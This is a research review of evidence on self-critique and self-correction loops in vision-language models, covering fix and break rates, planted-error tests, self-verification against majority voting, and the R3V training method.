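# Can vision-language models review and correct their own reasoning? The evidence on self-critique and self-correction loops

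## What a self-correction loop is and when it raises accuracy

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a receipt and ask what the drinks cost. VLMs often write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Here, the model might list a coffee at 3.20 and a juice at 4.20, then add them to get 7.40. Papers also call VLMs multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs). Much of what researchers know about self-correction comes from large language models (LLMs), which handle only text.

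In a self-correction loop, a model checks its own chain of thought for errors and tries to correct them. The model first answers, then produces a critique, which is a judgement of whether a step or an answer is right, with or without an explanation. It then writes a correction, which is a revised answer or chain of thought. Some versions skip the written critique and just ask the model to reconsider, and some run the loop several times. The method rests on the assumption that errors are easier to recognise than to avoid, which is true for some tasks but false for many others.

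### Kinds of loop

Self-correction loops differ in where the feedback comes from. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where the model gets no outside information about whether its first answer was right. Outside feedback can come from a search engine, a person, a different model, or a code interpreter that runs the model's program. A loop with a code interpreter may work very well, but much of its success is due to the interpreter, so it is weak evidence that the model can judge its own reasoning.

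The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) separates correction during training, during generation and after the answer is complete. Step-wise correction revises a step in the middle of one chain of thought, while response-wise correction rewrites a finished response. Step-wise correction can happen without any special prompt. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues planted errors in the chains of thought of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that the models often recovered within the same response. Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own, though, since the model would probably not have written them.

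Some developers run a self-correction loop whenever the model answers a user, which takes extra computation for every question, with no known answer to check the correction against. Others run it beforehand to make training data, as in the R3V experiments, which train a VLM on its own right and wrong chains of thought. Training questions usually come with known answers, so the developer can throw out bad corrections. A loop is closed if the model's own judgements become its training signal or next input with no outside check. A systematic mistake in those judgements can then feed back into the model. One possible mistake of this kind is self-preference bias, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than they deserve.

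### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

To correct an answer deliberately, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. It can fail at any one of these even if it is capable of the others. It may approve a wrong solution that it could have repaired, detect an error but rewrite a sound step, or locate the faulty step but not know how to fix it.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these abilities separately in three older models, on 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a text-only set of grade-school maths questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 82% of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27% of them when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% of its 148 wrong solutions but repaired 29%. Haiku may have repaired more than it flagged because a model asked to verify a solution can solve the problem again,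 and sometimes get it right, without noticing the original error. Li offers the same explanation.

Hints about the error's location did worse. When each model received its own guess about where the error was, the repair rate fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8, but on only 30 errors. Because the hints came from the models themselves, the drop suggests that they located errors poorly, and correct locations might well have helped.

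Li tested only solutions that were already wrong, a gap that recurs throughout this literature. A model that labelled every solution wrong would have scored 100% on detection. GPT-3.5 repaired 68% of its errors in up to three rounds, but the sample contained no correct answers, so Li could not measure how often the model would have changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

### The condition for a net gain

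Spoiled answers need a place in the accounts. Let A be the share of questions the model gets right at first. The fix rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that a correction round makes right. The break rate, B, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Before the round a share 1 − A of all questions is wrong, so the round gains (1 − A)F. A share A is right, so the round loses AB. The change in accuracy is therefore

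(1 − A)F − AB

and the round helps only if F is greater than B multiplied by A/(1 − A). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, sets out the same accounting and stresses that it is an identity. It holds exactly for any revision step, provided that one rule scores the same questions before and after.

Take a model with a first accuracy of 80%. Of 100 questions it has 80 right and 20 wrong. A break rate of 5% costs it 4 answers, and to win back 4 out of 20 it needs a fix rate of 20%. F must exceed four times B. The multiplier climbs quickly as the model improves:

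| First accuracy | F must exceed B multiplied by | Fix rate needed to offset a 5% break rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |
| 98% | 49 | none is high enough |

Stronger models thus have more to lose from revising, because more of their answers are already right and fewer need fixing. One of Reitich's experiments shows this with outside feedback. The open-weight model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing worked solutions from another model, Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Even correcting all 81 wrong answers would not have made up for the 114 it lost. When Mistral instead revised its answers after seeing Llama's solutions, it corrected 263, changed 10 right answers to wrong ones,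 and rose from 35% to 85% accuracy.

Strong models may also gain less because the errors they still make are the hard ones. Li proposes this because DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models, repaired the smallest share of its errors (17%), and those errors were more often misreadings of the problem than slips in arithmetic. The evidence is thin, since the 17% is based on 30 errors, with a confidence interval of 6% to 35%, and the models themselves labelled the error types.

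However, strong models can also break fewer answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong for five models. On the open-ended part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 81%. Its fix rate works out at only about 9%, but its break rate was about 0.5%, so its accuracy rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 35% on the multiple-choice part. A model that starts that low can gain with a much lower fix rate relative to its break rate, but Haiku still lost half a percentage point because it broke more than a third of its right answers.

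F and B tend to rise together. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits self-correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones, and finds that when prompts or worked examples push a model towards one, it gets worse at the other. A sterner request to look for mistakes may therefore raise both rates, and whether that improves accuracy depends on A.

The same condition applies each time the loop runs. If the fix rate F and the break rate B stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards F/(F + B), wherever it started. With a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 5%, that level is 80%. A model at 60% climbs to 65% after one round and about 69% after two, while a model at 90% falls to 87.5% after one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, derives a formula of this form, in which the distance to a ceiling shrinks by a constant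 factor each round. Real models are less regular. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further rounds did not consistently raise accuracy, and that freely written answers often improved in the first round or two and then drifted.

### Results from text-only tests

Early papers reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues re-ran some of the methods and traced much of the gain to the answer key. The original procedures compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so a right answer never faced revision. In terms of the formula, the key forces B to zero, and then any fix rate above zero counts as progress. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. Without it, accuracy slipped to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the same model fell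 from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round. (An audit of box refinement, in which a VLM adjusts the box it has drawn around an object, turns on the same use of the key.)

GPT-4's score on GSM8K also fell, from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183. Reitich points out that we can learn little from such totals. GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to fix, so it may have fixed none and broken eight, or fixed all nine and broken 17. Only a record of each answer before and after review could show which happened.

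Huang and colleagues also tested whether the extra computation would raise accuracy more if it were used for majority voting, which samples several answers and takes the most frequent one, with no judging step. On GSM8K, a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while majority voting over nine responses reached 88.2%. A loop that improves on the model's first answer may therefore still be less accurate than majority voting with the same number of responses.

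A year later Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field and put the bottleneck in the critique. Models could usually revise well when the feedback was reliable, but they had trouble producing reliable feedback on themselves. The survey found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself in general tasks, and it identified three conditions under which self-correction does work:

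- The task makes checking much easier than answering. In the Game of 24, for instance, a player must combine four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check the sum.
- A reliable outside source, such as a code interpreter, supplies the feedback.
- Developers have trained the model to correct, often on more than 100,000 examples.

Kamoi and colleagues add that a fair test requires the first answer to be as good as the model can make it. Some studies gave the model a poor first prompt and a better one at the correction stage, then counted the difference as self-correction. Huang and colleagues showed this on a task that asks for text containing a given list of concepts. A clearer first prompt raised the initial score from 53.0% to 81.8%, and the correction loop then lowered it to 75.1%.

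Later work is more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark that tests eleven correction methods on seven sets of questions. Self-Refine, a loop in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, gained 6.7 points on competition maths and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the models averaged 18.6% on GPQA before correction, below the 25% expected from random guessing on its four-option questions. Some of the first answers probably failed on format, and a second pass can fix that without improving the reasoning. Reflexion without its external tools lost between 10 and 19 points on five of the six sets where it ran.

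CorrectBench also gives fix and break rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as it reviewed answers from several models. With Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes and answers checking questions about a draft, it fixed 32% of wrong answers and broke 8% of correct ones on GPQA. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that need more than one fact, it fixed 52% and broke 7%. Applying the formula to Claude's own initial accuracies gives only approximate gains, since the drafts were not all its own. The expected gain is about 19 points on GPQA, where Claude starts at 32%, but a fifth of a point on HotpotQA, where it starts at 88%, even though its fix and break rates are better there.

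Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues place in this group, was about as accurate after self-correction as before on most question sets, with slight gains on some and slight losses on others, and the process took extra time. The researchers attribute this to such models already checking their work while writing the first answer. QwQ-32B gained more, but it started from a much lower accuracy. CorrectBench has about 100 questions per set and reports no error bars, so differences of a point or two mean little.

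The most recent tests are more favourable to self-correction, at least where answers are easy to check. Stav and colleagues found the largest gains on SAT, a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Self-correction raised Mistral Large's accuracy on SAT from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100% without turning any of Gemini's correct answers into wrong ones. Across the BBEH tasks, gains tended to be larger on more verifiable tasks (a rank correlation of 0.65), although verifiability was rated by other language models.

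In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had thirteen frontier models choose the best of four computer system designs, ranked by a simulator that contained a planted flaw. Twelve of the models made more correct choices after a review turn. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, began with 153 of 174 right, then changed 14 choices from wrong to right and 1 from right to wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 but changed 15 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 2. The review prompt directed the models to the simulator's limitations and let them open files they had skipped, so part of the improvement may come from new reading. The study also did not compare the review turn with an independent second attempt. Still, the text-only evidence no longer fits a blanket claim that models cannot correct their reasoning unaided.

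### Selecting answers and training the model

A model can also review its work by choosing among several attempts. In self-verification, a model judges which of its own answers is right, or whether a given one is. The upper limit is oracle selection, which uses the correct answer to pick the best attempt and so isn't available to a deployed system. Self-verification can fall well short of that limit. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that GPT-5.4-mini had a right solution among eight samples on 54.7% of a set of competition maths problems, but picked a right one on only 41.9%. Reporting the first figure as a loop's performance overstates it, because the model did not make those selections itself.

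When prompting falls short, developers train the model, and most of this work on VLMs uses three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs, such as a flawed solution followed by its correction. Preference training teaches a model to favour outputs labelled better over those labelled worse. Its two common forms are DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, samples a group of responses to the same question and rewards each one relative to the group's average, which makes above-average responses more likely.

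### What images add

In the text-only tasks on which models correct themselves best, the text contains everything needed to check an answer. For example, a model can substitute values into a logic formula and see whether it comes out true. When a question is about an image, the text may not contain everything needed for the check.

Suppose a VLM looks at a bar chart and writes that sales were 40 in 2019 and 70 in 2020, a rise of 30, but the 2019 bar is actually at 60. The subtraction is correct, so even a careful critic could not find the error by rereading the chain of thought alone. Detecting the error requires looking at the chart again, and locating it means finding the misread bar as well as the sentence that reports it. To repair the error, the model has to read the bar more accurately the second time, but it may misjudge the height again for the same reason. Majority voting can fail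 in the same way, since eight samples can share one misreading.

The image normally stays in the VLM's input while it writes its critique, so the model can check its reasoning against the image. Experiments are needed to determine whether the critique draws on the image or only on the text already written. Most of these experiments use open-weight VLMs with about 2 to 235 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

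## Tests of models that were not specially trained to correct themselves

Many experiments take an existing VLM and change only its task. Researchers have had these models review a finished answer, continue from a planted error, or choose among several of their own answers. Most of the models had no training in self-correction, though many had learned to write long chains of thought. VL-Rethinker is a partial exception because its training included a small amount of reflection data.

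### Reviewing a finished answer

*Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Liao, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test that used a simple visual task, naming the object in a given region of a photograph. The researchers took 100 images each from ADE20k and COCO, two collections in which people had outlined and labelled the objects. They tested three open-weight models and GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time. After a model named an object, they told it to "Carefully review and refine your answer".

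All four models got worse on ADE20k. GPT-4V fell from 40% to 22% after one review and was at 23% after three. Results on COCO were similar, except that CogVLM, which started at only 15%, gained about a point. The scoring may explain part of the drop, because a program matched each answer to the nearest label on a fixed list, and a long, hedged revision may match less well than a one-word first answer.

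Liao and colleagues then replaced the open-ended review with a narrower check. They showed the same model the object cropped from the photograph or, for GPT-4V, marked with an overlay and a number, and asked whether the label fitted, yes or no. If the model answered no, they told it that its last label had failed the check and had it try again. If it answered yes, the label stood. In another version, the yes or no came from the answer key.

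| Model (accuracy on ADE20k, %) | First answer | Bare request to review | Model's own yes/no check | Yes/no from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.9 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| ViP-LLaVA | 35.9 | 25.7 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| CogVLM | 16.0 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4V | 40.4 | 23.0 | 42.4 | 53.3 |

The bare request ran for three rounds. The yes/no versions ran for five, or three with GPT-4V.

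The yes/no check raised every model's accuracy, though ViP-LLaVA gained less than a point. One likely reason for the gains is that the check lets a model change only the answers it rejects, whereas a bare request lets it change any answer. Fewer right answers are then open to revision, which should lower the break rate.

The models also detected errors better this way. Liao and colleagues measured detection with an F1 score, which is high only if a model flags most of its wrong answers and few of its right ones. The score rose from 51 to 62 out of 100 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 22 to 41 for CogVLM. But the new check changed both the question and the picture, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from seeing the region more clearly. Human annotators also supplied the outlines, whereas a model that has misread one bar in a chart would have to work out for itself which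 part of the image to crop.

LLaVA-1.5 scored 53% with feedback from the answer key and 40% when it checked its own answers, so unreliable critiques accounted for much of the shortfall. The models also made errors even when Liao and colleagues told them the correct label. LLaVA-1.5 then gave the right answer 95% of the time, but ViP-LLaVA only 75%.

In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) found that longer reasoning did not solve the problem. They tested LLaVA-CoT, an 11-billion-parameter model that learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 worked examples, and VL-Rethinker, which learned through reinforcement learning. They used questions from MMStar, a general test of perception and reasoning, and MathVista, a set of maths problems with diagrams and photographs. After each model answered, they either prompted it to improve its response or gave it a critique from another model.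 The critics were Critic-V, which was trained to critique, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Neither the prompt nor the critiques helped, and in some cases accuracy fell. Whichever critic supplied the feedback, accuracy ended up close to where it had started. This seems to conflict with the gains from reliable feedback in the earlier test, but the critiques may simply have been poor. Ding and Zhang asked for a critique of every answer, including the right ones, which may have encouraged the critics to object to sound reasoning. They also report only overall accuracy, which does not reveal the fix and break rates. (The failures led Ding and Zhang to train a model of their own to correct itself.)

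*History-Guided Iterative Visual Reasoning with Self-Correction* (2026) reports a large gain from a prompting loop that shows the model the image again in each round, together with its earlier answers. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion parameters, reached 78.9% on the school-science test ScienceQA after an average of 2.57 responses per question, a 107% improvement over the baseline. That puts the baseline at about 38%, which is low for a multiple-choice test. A weak first prompt or answers in the wrong format could explain some of the gain, as with the GPQA results in CorrectBench.

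### Continuing from a planted error

A model that fails to review a finished answer might still detect a mistake while reasoning. To test this, Ding and Zhang used a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, to pick an influential step in the first half of each chain of thought and make it wrong by changing a number or phrase. LLaVA-CoT or VL-Rethinker then continued from the altered step, with the image still in its input.

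Accuracy fell to about 25%, which Ding and Zhang compare to random guessing. They also searched the rest of each response for signs of reflection, such as "wait", "however" or "check". On MathVista's 1,000 questions, these signs appeared in 104 of LLaVA-CoT's responses and 94 of VL-Rethinker's. Of the responses with these signs, 27.9% of LLaVA-CoT's and 63.8% of VL-Rethinker's were correct.

LLaVA-CoT was about as accurate when it used reflective wording as it was overall. VL-Rethinker was far more accurate when it reflected. It may have recovered from the error in many of those cases, but the questions may also have been easier. Either way, reflection was too rare to help much, because it accompanied only about 60 right answers out of 1,000.

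The word search is a crude measure because it counts uses of "however" that are unrelated to the error and misses cases where a model returns to the right number without comment. But accuracy was about 25%, so models cannot have done this often.

Some of the planted errors may have been detectable from the text alone. Ding and Zhang gave Qwen an example about an equilateral triangle with sides of 4x, 6x − 1 and 2x + 1, which makes x equal to 0.5. In the altered version, the sides are 4x, 9x − 7 and 2x − 1. Setting 4x equal to 9x − 7 gives x = 1.4, but setting it equal to 2x − 1 gives x = −0.5. A model could notice this contradiction without looking at the image, but it would have to return to the image to find the correct lengths.

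The errors came from Qwen, so the VLMs may have been able to read the right values themselves. The large fall in accuracy therefore suggests that they often failed to check a step they could have got right, but it does not show how often they would catch their own misreadings.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, planted the error at the start of the reasoning. Their "Wrong-Think" test used five models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The questions covered basic visual skills such as counting and judging where objects are. For example, a model might be asked whether a lamp is above a table when it is. The researchers begin the model's chain of thought with a restatement of the question and the false claim that the lamp is not above the table, and the model has to continue from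 there.

Accuracy fell substantially, though less for some models than for others. VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 ended up assigning almost no probability to the correct option. In a related test, four of the models had to draw a box around a described object, with reasoning that began with a false statement about which side of the image it was on. The average overlap between their boxes and the correct ones fell by 11% for Vision-R1, 19% for Video-R1, 22% for VLAA-Thinker and 80% for SpaceR.

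Adding the words "but I think" after the false statement restored much of the lost accuracy on the original questions. In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues planted a true statement instead. Accuracy rose, and adding "but" then lowered it, although a model that checked the image at that point should have kept the true statement. This suggests that the earlier recovery was not self-correction, and that "but" partly cued the models to contradict whatever came before it.

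Models sometimes gave the right final answer without correcting their reasoning. Zhao and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-32B to judge whether each final answer matched the chain of thought's conclusion. Many right answers followed reasoning that ended on a different option, and the models that best kept their accuracy were also the least consistent. Accuracy on Wrong-Think therefore overstates how often the models corrected the planted thought.

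The five models also rarely expressed uncertainty when given the option, choosing "I'm not sure" in only 0.7% to 8.4% of Wrong-Think cases on average. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on examples that included true and false opening thoughts and captions. It became much better at resisting false captions but improved less at resisting false thoughts. They suggest that a model tends strongly to continue a chain of thought once it has begun, but can treat a caption as optional information.

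### Choosing among several answers

In self-verification, the model only has to recognise the best of its existing answers, not repair them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this method with majority voting in *Aha Moment Revisited*. They tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning, and one without this extra training, Qwen2-VL-2B. They used 754 geometry problems from GeoQA and 1,000 problems from MathVista.

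Each model wrote four or eight answers to a question. For self-verification, it then saw all of them in one prompt and picked the one that best answered the question. Wu and colleagues ran this step once with the image and once without it. As a baseline they used greedy decoding, which produces a single answer by taking the most probable next token at every step. The GeoQA results with four samples were:

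| Model (accuracy on GeoQA, %) | Greedy answer | Majority voting | Self-verification with image | Self-verification without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 28.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.2 | 44.6 | 43.9 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 46.4 | 27.5 | 31.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 52.1 | 44.3 | 46.2 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

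VLAA-Thinker-3B shows the largest loss. It scored 44.2% with one greedy answer and 46.4% with voting, but self-verification scored 27.5% with the image and 31.6% without it. Poor judgement alone is unlikely to explain this, because picking one of its four answers at random would be about as accurate as a single sample, probably close to 44%. Wu and colleagues report that the VLAA-Thinker models tended to solve the problem again when asked to choose an answer, so the low scores partly reflect a failure to follow instructions.

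VL-Rethinker-7B's scores show no such collapse, so they are clearer evidence of how well a model judges its own answers. Self-verification with the image used extra computation but was slightly less accurate than one greedy answer, while voting among the model's answers gained almost two points.

R1-VL-7B is an exception, scoring 44.6% for self-verification with the image and 44.2% for voting. The difference is only three problems out of 754, and with eight samples voting was ahead again, 46.9% to 45.8%. Self-verification had a similarly small lead with Qwen2-VL-2B. Across both question sets and both sample sizes, voting beat self-verification with the image in 19 of 20 comparisons for the five models trained with reinforcement learning.

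The gap between voting and self-verification with the image varied widely on MathVista. With four samples, VL-Rethinker-7B scored 75.4% with voting and 75.0% with self-verification, while R1-VL-2B scored 52.7% and 39.2%. More samples did not reliably improve self-verification. On GeoQA, going from four samples to eight raised VLAA-Thinker-3B's voting score to 48.3% but lowered its self-verification score with the image to 23.5%. A larger set is more likely to contain a right answer, but it also gives the model more wrong answers to choose from.

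Wu and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their conclusion that the models verify better without the image. Across the same 20 comparisons, including the image raised accuracy in nine, lowered it in ten and made no difference in one. On MathVista, VLAA-Thinker-7B scored 65.5% with the image and 58.2% without it. A model that properly checked its answers against a diagram should benefit from having the diagram, and these models did not consistently benefit. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it asked which of the "texts" better answered the question and did not tell the model to check them against the image.

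Wu and colleagues also examined "aha moments", in which a model appears to notice a mistake and change course. They used an OpenAI model to flag responses that contained backtracking or verification, and found no reliable benefit from these moments. On GeoQA, 65.5% of VL-Rethinker-7B's selected answers with such a moment were right under the best selection method, compared with 61.9% for voting over all questions. For VLAA-Thinker-7B, the figures were 49.5% and 52.1%. These comparisons do not show whether reflection helps, because a model may reflect more often on questions it finds hard. A fair test would compare responses to the same questions with and without reflection.

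For cases where the selected answer was wrong, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model had written a correct answer with an aha moment but not selected it. This happened in 2.7% of cases for R1-VL-2B and 19.5% for VL-Rethinker-7B, so better selection could correct some errors, at least for the stronger model. None of these models had been specifically trained to choose among their own answers. The R3V experiments add that training.

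### Evidence from larger models

Most of the models in these tests have only 2 to 13 billion parameters. A brief search found no 2026 study in which the newest frontier VLMs review and revise their own answers to questions about images. The gains that Stav and colleagues found for Gemini 3 Pro Preview were on text tasks, which did not require the model to re-examine an image.

The Wrong-Think study offers some indirect evidence. Zhao and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models lost less accuracy than the open-weight ones, and their answers agreed with their reasoning more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. But the closed models took a slightly different test, because outsiders cannot write the beginning of their chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues could only instruct them in the prompt to start from the false statement.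 A false statement in the prompt may be easier to reject than one already in the model's reasoning.

Newer models still have trouble diagnosing errors in reasoning they did not write. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, used GPT-5 to plant a single error in each of 1,997 chains of thought about images, then had human experts check the results. When told that an error was present, Gemini 3 Pro Preview identified its type 66.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 64.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 61.0%. The stronger group of human experts scored 89.5%. When the models first had to decide whether there was an error, their scores fell to 61.4%, 58.5% and 55.2%. So they sometimes approved a flawed solution whose error they could identify once they knew it was there.

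Every chain of thought in that test contained an error, so Shi and colleagues could not measure how often the models would object to sound reasoning. They found that models answered the original questions more accurately when they had diagnosed the error correctly. This suggests that a model is less able to find errors on the questions it is more likely to get wrong, although the models were judging errors planted by GPT-5 and not their own.

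*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models benefit from marking up an image as they reason. The model could use a separate tool to crop the image, highlight an object or draw a line, and then received the edited version. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% when it reasoned in text over the original image and 44.6% with the edited images. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.0% and 56.2%, respectively. The tool often failed to draw what the model had requested, so the lower scores may reflect faulty drawings more than the models' ability to use a second view.

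When Yan and colleagues replaced the edited images with misleading ones, GPT-5.5 fell further to 42.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 53.9%. The effect was much larger on some tasks, such as questions about the attributes of objects in 3D scenes, where Gemini fell from 91% to 75%. It evidently used the new images there, but often failed to reject false ones, even though it also had the original for comparison.

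## Training on self-generated mistakes: the R3V experiments

The models that did worse than majority voting in Wu and colleagues' tests had not been trained to choose among their own answers. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two VLMs to do this in *Vision-Language Models Can Self-Improve Reasoning via Reflection*. In their method, R3V, a model writes several solutions to each training question, and a program sorts them by whether the final answer is right. The model then trains on both the right and wrong solutions, practising how to correct a bad solution and how to pick the right answer out of three.

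### STaR, the method R3V extends

R3V builds on the Self-Taught Reasoner, a text-only method that Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022). STaR needs questions with known answers but only a few worked examples. The model is shown these examples, then writes a chain of thought and an answer for every training question. The developers keep the chains of thought that end in the right answer, fine-tune the original model on them, and use the new model to write the next batch. They repeat this until accuracy stops rising.

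A model learns nothing this way from questions it gets wrong, so for those questions Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer alone. With GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, STaR reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 68.8% without the hints. Fine-tuning on answers alone reached 60.0%.

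Hints can also produce false reasoning. *See, Think, Learn* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2025) gives an example in which a VLM was asked which of two animals was adapted to hide in a sandy desert. Without a hint, the model correctly described the lizard as the desert animal but chose the polar bear's option. When the correct option was marked, the model chose the lizard's option but wrote that the polar bear was adapted to the desert. STaR would keep this second response as training data.

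Cheng and colleagues describe STaR without its hints, so they probably compared R3V with the simpler version, which trains only on correct solutions.

### One round of R3V

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5, two VLMs from 2023 that reasoned poorly at first. Before the first round, the researchers therefore used distillation, fine-tuning the VLMs on chains of thought from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. GPT-4o wrote reasoning for only 536 to 1,000 questions per task. For ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, it did so for 800 of the 7,398 training questions.

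Each round then has four steps:

1. The current model writes three solutions to every training question.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known answer, or label, and adds the solution to a pool of right or wrong solutions. The pools carry over from earlier rounds.
3. The program builds training examples for three exercises from the most recent solutions in each pool.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on these examples, together with GPT-4o's reasoning and the bare question-and-answer pairs. The resulting model writes the solutions for the next round.

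Each exercise has its own loss, a number that training tries to lower. Let I be the image, x the question and â the label. A solution y contains a chain of thought and an answer, with y⁺ for a right solution and y⁻ for a wrong one. C is a set of three candidate solutions. M(y⁺ | x, I) is the probability that the model gives to the text y⁺ when its input is the question and image. The three losses are:

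- Imitation: L_SFT = −Σ log M(y⁺ | x, I). The model learns to write the right solution from the question and image alone.
- Self-refine: L_REF = −Σ log M(y⁺ | y⁻, x, I). The model learns to write the right solution when its input also contains a wrong one.
- Self-select: L_SEL = −Σ log M(â | x, I, C). The model learns to give the right answer when its input also contains three candidates, of which one or two are right.

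The total loss is the sum of the three losses. Each has a minus sign, so it falls as the model gives more probability to the target text.

Consider again a bar chart with sales of 60 in 2019 and 70 in 2020, and a question about how much sales rose. The labeled answer is 10. Suppose the model writes three solutions. In the first, it reads the bars as 40 and 70 and answers 30. In the second, it reads them correctly and answers 10. In the third, it misreads them as 50 and 60 but still answers 10. The program marks the first solution wrong and the other two right. R3V uses the most recent right solution, so the third solution is the target for the imitation exercise. It is also the target for self-refine, which takes the first solution as input. Self-select takes all three solutions as input and has the answer 10 as its target.

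The third solution misread both bars, but the errors cancelled out and its answer was correct. R3V can't detect this because it compares only final answers. Two of the three exercises would therefore train the model to write the misreading. Self-refine would even use it as the correction of a solution that had read one of the bars properly.

The loop depends on external labels to decide which solutions count as right. The labels also limit which questions are useful, because self-refine and self-select need both right and wrong solutions to the same question. A question that the model always gets wrong contributes only its answer, without any reasoning.

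In self-refine training, the draft is always wrong. The prompt tells the model to judge whether the draft is correct and refine it, but a model could do well in training by rewriting every draft. This training may therefore raise the fix rate, but it gives the model no practice in leaving right answers alone, so the break rate could rise too. Cheng and colleagues measured neither rate, and they used the self-refine prompt only in training.

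### Results and the choice of baseline

Cheng and colleagues trained and tested the models on six tasks. Besides ChartQA, these were TabMWP (maths problems about tables), CLEVR-Math (adding and removing objects in simple scenes), GeoQA (geometry), M³CoT (questions from several school subjects and everyday life) and MiniWob (writing code to operate a web page). Training on bare answers does not apply to MiniWob, so the published average for that method covers the other five tasks, while the averages for the other methods cover all six. The table also gives averages recalculated over those five tasks.

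| Training method (average accuracy, %) | Qwen-VL, six tasks | Qwen-VL, five shared tasks | LLaVA-1.5, six tasks | LLaVA-1.5, five shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | – | 52.0 | – | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o distillation | 48.47 | 47.9 | 45.24 | 42.2 |
| STaR | 59.28 | 55.5 | 55.81 | 51.8 |
| R3V | 64.37 | 60.7 | 59.03 | 54.8 |

The abstract reports a relative improvement of 23% to 60% over distillation. The full results for Qwen-VL show a slightly wider range, from 15% on M³CoT to 62% on MiniWob. But distillation is a weak baseline. With each model, fine-tuning on answers without reasoning beat it on four of the five shared tasks, all except ChartQA. The distilled models were also trained on worked reasoning for at most 1,000 questions per task, whereas R3V could add reasoning for every question the model solved.

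R3V outperformed bare-answer training, a harder baseline, on all five shared tasks with both models. Its average lead on these tasks was 8.7 points for Qwen-VL and 5.8 for LLaVA-1.5. The published averages suggest larger leads of 12.4 and 10.0 points because MiniWob raises R3V's average. STaR scored lower than bare-answer training on CLEVR-Math with both models and on GeoQA with LLaVA-1.5.

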